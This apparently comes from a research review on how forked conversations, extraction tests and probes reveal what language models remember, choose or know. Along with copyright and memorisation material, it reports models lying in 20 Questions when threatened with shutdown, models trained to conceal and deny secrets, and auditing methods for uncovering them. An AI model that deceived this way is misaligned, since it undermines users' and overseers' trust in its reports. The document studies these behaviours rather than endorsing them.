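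Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used forking to measure a model's self-consistency. The model hosts a game of Hangman, in which it picks a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter goes. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation. In one copy, they ask for the word. In each of the others, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate. The five candidates include the revealed word and are meant to fit everything the host has shown. The model is self-consistent if it says yes to the word it revealed and no to the other four.

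In a second task, which imitates a training exercise for doctors, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The candidates are illnesses that fit its answers.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four reasoning models on both tasks, with 50 runs per condition. In the ordinary condition, they deleted the model's private reasoning after each turn, as many chat products do. In another condition they kept it, and in a third they had the model maintain a short private note. The percentages of self-consistent runs were:

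| Task and condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, ordinary | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, ordinary | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

These models can host Hangman when they have somewhere to write the secret word, but nearly always fail otherwise. When their reasoning is kept, it stays in the transcript they receive but is hidden from the player, so they only have to reread the word. Four commercial and academic memory systems didn't help, with scores between 0 and 14%. They save facts from the public conversation, which never contained the secret word.

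On the diagnosis task, keeping the reasoning raised three of the models' scores considerably, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 16%. In the ordinary condition, this model often named its illness during the questioning. Baldelli and colleagues count that as a failure even if the model is consistent afterwards, so a low score can reflect a failure to keep the illness secret as well as poor memory.

How a model fails also depends on the task. In the ordinary condition, GPT-OSS 120B tended to deny every illness on the diagnosis task but to affirm several words in Hangman. Someone who saw the results of only one task might take the denials as a sign that the model was hiding something, or the affirmations as an attempt to please the player.

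In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots. In one game, summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had picked a word and then lost it between turns. The first summary gave the word as "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. ChatGPT and Claude also played along, and all three chatbots agreed that they had no stored word when the researchers invited them to admit it. Those admissions are weaker evidence than the two summaries, because they are also reports that the models produce in response to a question.

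### A flaw in the impossibility proof

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no agent limited to the public transcript, the part of the conversation that the player sees, can do what their tasks require. The proof concerns games in which the secret and the rules determine the correct reply to every question. It is meant to show that such an agent can't meet two conditions at once. First, all its replies must match some fixed secret. Second, until the rules of the game single out that secret, at least one other must also fit the public transcript. In Hangman, the argument goes as follows:

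1. The player has guessed A, and the host has shown six spaces with an A in third place. "Planet" and "coarse" both fit.
2. The player guesses P. The correct reply is yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "coarse".
3. The agent's reply depends only on the public transcript, which is the same in both cases. The probability that it says yes must therefore also be the same.
4. It can't be certain to say yes and certain to say no, so it must be capable of a wrong reply for at least one of the two words.

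The fourth step is correct, but the agent might never pick the word on which it would fail. For example, an agent could pick "planet" in every game and work out each reply from the rules. All its replies would match a fixed secret, which meets the first condition. A player who had guessed only A couldn't tell whether the word was "planet" or "coarse", which meets the second. This agent needs no private record, so the theorem is false as stated.

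If the secret can differ between two runs with identical public transcripts, an agent limited to that transcript can't be certain of answering correctly in both. The agent can still have different secrets in different games by deriving them from the public text, for example by assigning a different word to each possible opening message, but the secret must then be the same in games with identical transcripts.

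Real models have favourite words. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python", and Qwen3 235B favoured "apple". These habits weren't enough to make the ordinary models self-consistent, so the models evidently weren't applying a fixed rule throughout the game. But a model that did apply one could pass the forked test without choosing anything during the conversation, because the word would come from its weights, as GPT-4o's preference for 7 does.

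Researchers can test whether a chat model has chosen the secret word it claims to have chosen by comparing runs with the same public transcript. If the model sticks to one word within each run but the word differs between runs, information about the word must exist outside that transcript. Behaviour alone would show this, but not whether the information is in the model's reasoning, a saved file or somewhere else.

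### Deferred commitment

A simpler approach is to ask the model partway through a game what it chose. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model what it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer changed on every turn with numbers but only 12% with objects. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as shifts in the model's internal belief about what it chose.

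Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that there may have been no earlier choice to shift, and uses "deferred commitment" for the error of taking the later report as proof of one. The argument applies to any game in which the model receives an instruction to choose a number secretly and replies only "DONE":

1. Every run has the same transcript up to this point, and therefore the same internal state, including the key-value cache.
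2. The researcher now asks for the number. This adds the same words to every transcript, so the states still match, and the model assigns the same probability to each possible answer.
3. The system picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. One run produces 3 and another produces 7.
4. The runs first differ at step 3. Nothing stored earlier could have marked one of them as the run with a 3 and the other as the run with a 7.

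This rules out a choice specific to each run, as does the corrected version of Baldelli and colleagues' theorem. It does not show whether the shared state already favours 7, or even determines it. If the system always takes the most probable answer, every run may end with 7, but that answer comes from a state that includes the question. To find out whether the earlier state contained a 7, a researcher would have to examine or alter that state, for example by concept injection, which adds a known concept to a model's activations.

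Shkolnikov tested the argument on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The software wrote "DONE" and all later yes-or-no answers into the transcript, so the models generated nothing before the test question. At six points in the game, the software copied the state, asked which option the model had chosen, and recorded the probability of each of the ten answers.

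In the main condition, the probabilities were spread across the ten options, and repeated questions produced changes like those Luo and colleagues had observed. In a second condition, the prompt also contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the changes almost disappeared. When the question asked for the number listed under the chosen option instead of its position, the models were right in all 160 cases.

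In another condition, the software let the model pick an option by sampling and added that option to the transcript. The model's later answers matched it in about 99% of copies. Its explanations also matched the sampled option, so a model can give a reason for a choice made by random draw. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, the model repeated that reason.

The second condition shows that the question can recover a choice when there is one, which makes the spread of answers in the main condition more informative. It doesn't test private memory, since the model could reread the sentence about option 8. In the main condition, two of the scripted answers narrowed the options from ten to one. They would have contradicted a model that had settled on a different option, so some of the changes may come from the model adjusting to them. Shkolnikov included a version in which the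 questions ruled nothing out and reports that the additional controls gave the same overall result.

Training can make a model's reports more consistent. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to keep its later answers close to its first one, and the share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. Their measurements can't show whether the trained model settles on an option early and refers back to it, or works out the same option again each time.

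### Bulls-and-Cows

The most recent evidence comes from five games of Bulls-and-Cows that Kocakir and Ugurdag played with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026 (*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, 2026). The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. A score of +2 −1 means two digits are correct and in the right place, and one more is correct but in the wrong place.

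There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list those that fit all the answers so far. The researchers' software drew each guess from this list, and the assistant contradicted itself as soon as the list was empty. It did so in every game:

| Game | First contradiction | Numbers left just before | What the assistant finally said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | A number that contradicted all 8 of its answers |
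| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | A number that contradicted 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | A number that contradicted 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | A number that contradicted 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | That it had forgotten the number |

In the fourth game, the assistant's first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The player guessed it, and the assistant replied that only two digits were in the right place.

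Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude from five contradictory games that the assistant had no number. That is plausible, but poor scoring could cause the same contradictions, and they point out that models make mistakes when they compare digits. As in the Yes-No game, a useful control would be to tell the assistant a number and see how often it scores guesses correctly.

Whether a chat model can keep a number also depends on the product. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, some systems discard private reasoning after each turn, newer Claude models keep it by default, and OpenAI lets developers choose to keep it. They found no documentation of what ChatGPT Voice does. A current model that has kept its reasoning might therefore be telling the truth when it says it has a number in mind, if it wrote one down in that reasoning.

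A host can also avoid contradictions without ever having a number. Suppose the possible numbers are 1 to 4 and the player asks whether the number is above 2. A host that picked its number at random says yes half the time. A host with no number can work out that two of the four possible numbers would give a yes, and also say yes half the time. If the answer is yes and the player then asks "Is it 3?", both hosts again say yes half the time. Any given sequence of answers is as likely from one host as from the other. In simulated games of Bulls-and-Cows, a computer player needed 5.92 guesses on average against each kind of host.

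The answers from complete games therefore cannot be used to tell these two hosts apart. Forking can, because the host with a number will always answer a repeated question the same way after a rewind, while the host without one will sometimes change its answer. In the simulations, a dishonest host that always gave the answer leaving the most possibilities open made games 41% longer without ever contradicting itself.

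Players who can't rewind the game need another kind of proof. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server pick the number and publish a hash before the first guess. A hash is a short value that is easy to calculate from the number and some random data, but finding a different number that fits it is infeasible. At the end, the server reveals the number and the random data, and the player checks that they produce the same hash. A match proves that the number existed before the game began. However, this shows memory in the system as a whole rather than in the model, because the server stores the number and the model doesn't see it until the end.

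### Secrets that are already in the transcript

Psychologists measure working memory with n-back tests, in which participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one n places earlier. People must remember the recent letters, but a language model still has every letter in its transcript. Huang and colleagues object that such tests measure how well a model uses its context window rather than whether it can hold something in mind.

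Low scores are also hard to interpret. An earlier study concluded that GPT-3.5 has a working memory limit of about three items, similar to a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name both the current letter and the earlier one, so each answer showed which letter the model had looked up. On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right earlier letter only 9% of the time. It almost always named the previous letter, as if the task were 1-back, even after corrections. A person who made these errors would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B tended to start with the right task and switch to an easier one as their mistakes accumulated in the transcript.

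Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and, after worked examples of increasing difficulty, 72% of the time on 10-back. The model did well at finding and using earlier text, but these results are weak evidence of whether it could retain a letter that had left the transcript.

Where the secret is stored also affects whether a false answer counts as a lie. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) forked games of 20 Questions in which the model had to write its chosen object in a separate field at every turn. Under neutral instructions, no model denied all the candidates. When the prompt added that the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. These denials contradicted the choice the model had written down. The models Huang and colleagues tested also denied every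 number, but they had not written down a choice.

A secret in the transcript can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't report it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and picked the one it thought was written with a given secret word. Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about a man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly worse than guessing. Short jokes didn't reveal the word, partly because some models told the same stock joke whatever the word was.

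This method could also test whether a model has made a choice it claims to have made. A researcher could fork the conversation just after the model says it has chosen a word, then ask for a story in one copy and for the word in the other. The requests need separate copies because otherwise the model could pick a word to suit its story. The researcher would repeat this many times with identical public transcripts. If each story matches the word from its own run better than words from other runs, something must have distinguished the runs before the fork.

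## What answers and copied text show about knowledge in the weights

The secret words in those stories were in the model's transcript, but anything a model keeps from training is in its weights. Most people can judge what is there only from what the model writes, so they may overestimate or underestimate what it has stored. A chatbot that quotes a newspaper article may have just found it on the web, and one that fails to answer a question may still have the answer in its weights.

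### When a copy is evidence of storage

A short correct answer is weak evidence of storage, because a model can often guess it. A model trained on no text about a novelist called Sigurðardóttir can still answer that she is probably from Iceland. A long, exact copy of a text is stronger evidence, provided the text isn't in the transcript, because it is much harder for a model to produce one without having stored the text.

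Verbatim extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give a model 50 tokens from a book and calculate how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. They don't have to wait for the model to write the passage. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct ones:

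p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

This product shrinks quickly. Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

To see how high p gets when a model hasn't stored the text, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended, including the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages had a p as high as 10⁻¹⁵.

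These figures allow a rough comparison of storage and chance as explanations for a copied passage. Suppose someone gives a model 50 tokens from a novel and it replies with exactly the next 50. The probability of this might be 50% if the weights store the passage, and is below 10⁻¹⁵ if they don't. The copy is therefore at least 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely if the passage is stored. Someone who had put the chance of storage at one in a million should now put the odds at 500 million to one in favour. Even if a stored passage came out only once in 1,000 attempts, the odds would still be a million to one in favour.

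The calculation depends on the text being ordinary prose. If the passage is a list of Roman numerals, a model that has never seen that list might still give each correct token a probability of 99%. Then p would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and a perfect copy would be almost no evidence of storage. The strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely the copy would be without storage, and length is only a rough guide to that.

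### Which books a model has stored

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from a pirated collection called Books3. They chose half of the books at random and the rest by hand, including popular novels and books by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table gives the share of two novels that falls within passages above each level of p:

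| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
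| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a text's presence in the training data is a poor guide to whether the weights store it. Averages across many books are also a poor guide to any single book. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorised practically all of *1984*.

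Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters of a *Harry Potter* book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue, using a search method that looks for the most probable continuation and involves no randomness. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they supplied the next chapter heading. The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Apart from the opening characters and the headings, the model generated everything, so the book's text must have come from its weights.

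Extracting text from a model doesn't reveal which document the model learned it from. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues could extract four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These were famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned them elsewhere.

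### Training with and without the text

The most direct way to find out what a text contributed is to train one model with it and another without it. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two:

P(model completes the text | trained with it) − P(model completes the text | trained without it)

For a page of an obscure novel, the first probability might be 60% and the second almost zero. For a list of Roman numerals, both might be 60%, so the difference would be zero.

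In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages where the model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

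In a stricter version, they also deleted any stretch of text that had even five consecutive tokens in common with one of the passages. The share of passages that the new model could complete fell to about 1%.

Most of the passages that survived the weaker filter seem to have near-duplicates in the training data that the filter missed. Liu and colleagues searched the data for text similar to a few of these passages, picked at random, and found a near-duplicate of every one. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage by itself. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on the open model OLMo-2-1B, notes that many of the passages a model can complete are software licences and other boilerplate.

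The 40% figure is therefore weaker evidence against storage than it first appears. If one web page containing a famous speech is deleted from the training data, a model can still learn the speech from another page and store it. Its counterfactual memorisation of the deleted page is then close to zero, because that page made almost no difference. A publisher can test whether its own page made a difference by comparing models trained with and without it. Testing whether the speech is in the weights at all requires removing every version of it from the training data.

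Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can store a text in its weights even if no long piece of it appears in the training data. They took short texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as a post about how language models split up text, and made many damaged versions by replacing tokens at random. After further training on versions with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could write out the original post exactly. A developer who searched this training data for matching passages would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't have stored the text.

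Few people can afford to train a large model twice to settle a question about one document. The tests on new books and on Phi 4 are cheaper ways to see what happens when a text is missing from training. They are less exact, because a new book differs from an old one in other ways, and Phi 4 differs from Llama in much more than its training data.

### What two courts decided

Courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it trained on. They reached opposite results, but they had very different evidence.

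In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Klos (2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, so the argument was about memorisation and reproduction. GEMA relied on behavioural evidence, arguing that the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

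The court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the judges were convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the judges treated the memorised lyrics in the model as one reproduction and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers as another. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers preparing the training data, not the training itself.

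The factual inference is sound if the chatbot wasn't searching the web when it produced the lyrics. It had trained on them, and a long, accurate copy is very unlikely by chance. The evidence is strongest for the parts of a song that don't repeat, because once a model has written the chorus, it can copy later repetitions from its own transcript.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. It was left with a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

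The High Court rejected this on 4 November. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can count as an article under the relevant law, and that training on Getty's pictures had altered Stable Diffusion's weights. But it found that the weights had only ever held learned patterns and features, never the visual information in the pictures, so the model wasn't an infringing copy.

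According to Barry Sookman (2025), Getty argued that it didn't need to show a reproduction in the weights, because it was enough that making the model would have been an infringement if Stability had done it in the UK. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about whether image generators ever store pictures. Learned patterns are also hard to distinguish from stored information when they are specific enough to regenerate a work. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model contains a work if the work can be reproduced from it, however the weights encode it.

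Neither judgment is final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). By then the same Munich court had also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates music, though that ruling isn't final either. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), whether the AI stores the songs is central to the case. Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using some of them during development, including "Forever Young".

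In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that an infringing copy needn't involve an actual copy, so a win wouldn't establish that Stable Diffusion has any pictures in its weights.

Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that courts will have to look at each work separately. A model can contain nearly all of one plaintiff's book and almost nothing of another's, so they think class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

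### Answers that a model never gives

The opposite error is to conclude that something is missing from the weights because it doesn't appear in the output. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A researcher who used their method with only the shorter prompts would have missed most of what the model had stored.

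In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether models have factual knowledge that their answers don't reveal. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by using a scoring method to compare correct and incorrect answers to a question. The measure, K, is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to words. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked if the answer was correct. For an internal score, they trained a probe on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the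 internal score gives a higher K than any external score.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's answers received the following scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
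| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. K is 5/8 when they are scored by the model's probability of calling them true, and 8/8 when they are scored by the probe. But some of the probe's margins are narrow. It scored "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, and K counts this pair the same as one with a wide margin.

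Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The internal score gave a higher K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, K was 40% higher than with the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

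For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model had failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts at each. Its answers alone would have suggested that it lacked this knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers. This raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the model gave its most likely answer. When they added the correct answer to the list by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%. So for many questions, the obstacle was that the correct answer was not among the original 1,000.

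It is less clear that this knowledge is hidden from every behavioural test. The definition compares the internal score with all possible external scores, but the experiment used only three, and each model saw only one wording of each question. Asking the model whether an answer was true revealed much more than waiting for it to write the answer, and a better question might have revealed more still. How much of the probe's success reflects the model's knowledge, rather than what the probe learned for itself, also depends on how researchers train and check probes.

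### Storing a fact and recalling it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) pursues the idea that the right question might bring out a fact that other questions miss. Gekhman also co-wrote this study, but it relies entirely on behaviour. It separates encoding (having a fact in the weights) from recall (being able to produce it when asked).

The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. If a test contained only the second question, the model would seem to lack the fact.

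To test whether a fact is encoded, Calderon and colleagues try to recreate the conditions in which the model learned it. They take a Wikipedia page, cut it off just before the answer, and have the model continue. In a second version, they replace the last sentence with a question. If the model gives the right answer more than half the time in either version, they count the fact as encoded. For the fact to count as known, the model must pass a harder test without the page, answering each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions are in the original direction and two are reversed.

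The study covered 13 models and 2,150 facts. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third. Larger models encoded many more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

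Part of this gap comes from the way the tests count success. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). These figures are close to those for the strongest models, even though this hypothetical model is no worse at recall than at encoding. A real model's results on the same fact are unlikely to be independent, which would make the effect smaller, but the reported gap probably still overstates the difference between encoding and recall.

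The same problem affects the finding that models struggle with rare facts mostly because of recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, facts from the most and least visited pages differed by only 5 points in encoding (99.5% against 94.5%) but by 21 points in recall (84.6% against 63.3%). Small differences in the chance of passing each test would grow when a model has to pass four of them.

The comparison between the two directions is more convincing, because each involves the same number of questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues made the questions multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The models could therefore recognise the answer to a reversed question even when they couldn't produce it.

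Letting models reason in writing before they answered also helped. The reasoning models then correctly answered 40% to 65% of the questions about facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most 20% of those about facts they hadn't encoded. The facts don't take several steps to work out, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Models may have inferred or guessed the answers they got right without having encoded the facts, so counting those answers as stored knowledge would repeat the first error.

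Guessing could also inflate the encoding scores. A Wikipedia page contains many clues, and a strong model might use them to work out an answer that isn't in its weights. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that the page doesn't give away, and they didn't allow written reasoning in this part of the test. Running the test on pages about events after training would be a useful further check, much as Cooper and colleagues did with new books.

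Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may often be knowledge that a model can recall only in some contexts. If so, the model might state some of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe if it were given the right prompt. Nobody can know in advance which prompt will work, so a probe could still help find facts worth asking about.

### Facts that return after unlearning

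Developers face the same difficulty when they try to make a model unlearn something, usually because it is private, dangerous or copyrighted. The model may stop answering questions about it, but the studies cited in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* suggest that a little further training can often bring the information back.

How much such a return proves depends on the further training. If it includes the missing facts, the model may be learning them again. If it covers only other material and the facts return anyway, the weights must have kept something that helped produce them. Researchers can also give the same training to a model that never learned the facts. If the first model recovers them and the second doesn't, or takes much longer, the unlearning didn't remove everything. If the facts don't return, that is weaker evidence that they are gone, since a different kind of training might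 have brought them back.

The standard of comparison for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Liu and colleagues found that even models they retrained this way still completed many of the deleted passages. A model that can still produce a text after unlearning may have learned it from a near-duplicate, or the text may be easy to predict, so the output doesn't prove that the model kept anything from the deleted documents. A developer who wants to stop a model from producing something may also need to filter its output.

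### Models that deny what they know

A model can also have information, use it, and deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to do this so that they could compare ways of finding out the secret. They used three kinds of secret:

- a word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about but never says
- the user's gender, which the model takes into account in its advice but denies knowing
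- an instruction that arrives in code in the prompt, which the model follows but won't reveal.

Training put the first two secrets in the weights, although no training example stated either of them outright. The third is in the transcript.

Indirect behaviour was enough to show that the models had the information. Cywiński and colleagues gave the second model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. Without being told the gender, the original model did about as well as chance. The trained model did nearly as well as the original did when told the gender, so its denials were no evidence that it didn't know.

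Cywiński and colleagues then had a second, weaker model act as an auditor and try to guess each secret. In some tests the auditor was helped by methods that only give the first model text and read its replies, and in others it received information from that model's activations. One of these internal methods, the logit lens, converts activations from partway through the computation into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics.

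When the models answered ordinary questions, the internal methods considerably improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. To check that the information came from the secret, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

When the auditor instead questioned the models directly, output-based methods did best for two of the secrets, revealing the user's gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. The internal methods also improved on the auditor's unaided guesses for these two secrets, but by less.

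The result for the secret word changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, internal methods were very effective. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that they had trained the model on the word game without mixing in unrelated conversation, which biased its activations towards the secret and made the word unrealistically easy to read. After they corrected this, no method worked well when the auditor asked for the word directly. They still rate internal methods as the most effective for this secret, and output-based methods for the other two.

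These secrets are artificial and come from a single round of training, and a patient questioner might have discovered them through ordinary conversation. Secrets that arise in other ways could be harder to find by any method. But Cywiński and colleagues' explanation for the weaker internal results probably applies more widely. A model can refuse to name its secret word without using the word in its computation, so its activations during the refusal may contain no sign of the word even though the word is still in the weights.

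## What probes of internal state can show

Reading a model's internal state requires choosing which activations to read and how. The most common tool is a linear probe, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Training a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use linear probes to ask whether a language model's activations separate true statements from false ones. Their procedure is typical:

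1. Collect activations. The model reads 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researchers record its activations at the full stop, by which point it has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer for each statement.
2. Label them. True statements get a 1 and false ones a 0.
3. Fit a classifier. Using 1,116 of the statements, a program looks for the 4,096 weights that best predict the labels.
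4. Test it. The probe predicts the labels of the other 478 statements.

The probe's formula is p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where p is the probability that the label is 1. Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average across the training examples, w is the list of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Researchers call w a direction because p depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

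For example, suppose the internal state of the agent in the corridor is two numbers, and a probe for a red light has μ = (1, 4) and w = (2, −1). On a new run, the state halfway along is (2, 3.5). Subtracting μ leaves (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the probe predicts red. A state of (0.5, 4.5) gives a sum of −1.5 and a probability of red of about 0.18, so the probe predicts green.

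If a probe usually predicts the colour correctly from the model's internal state, the colour is decodable. But a probe can also score well because it has memorised the answers, because the labels coincide with something simpler, or because the input reveals the answer. Even if none of these explains the score, the model may never use the information.

### Probes that memorise the answers

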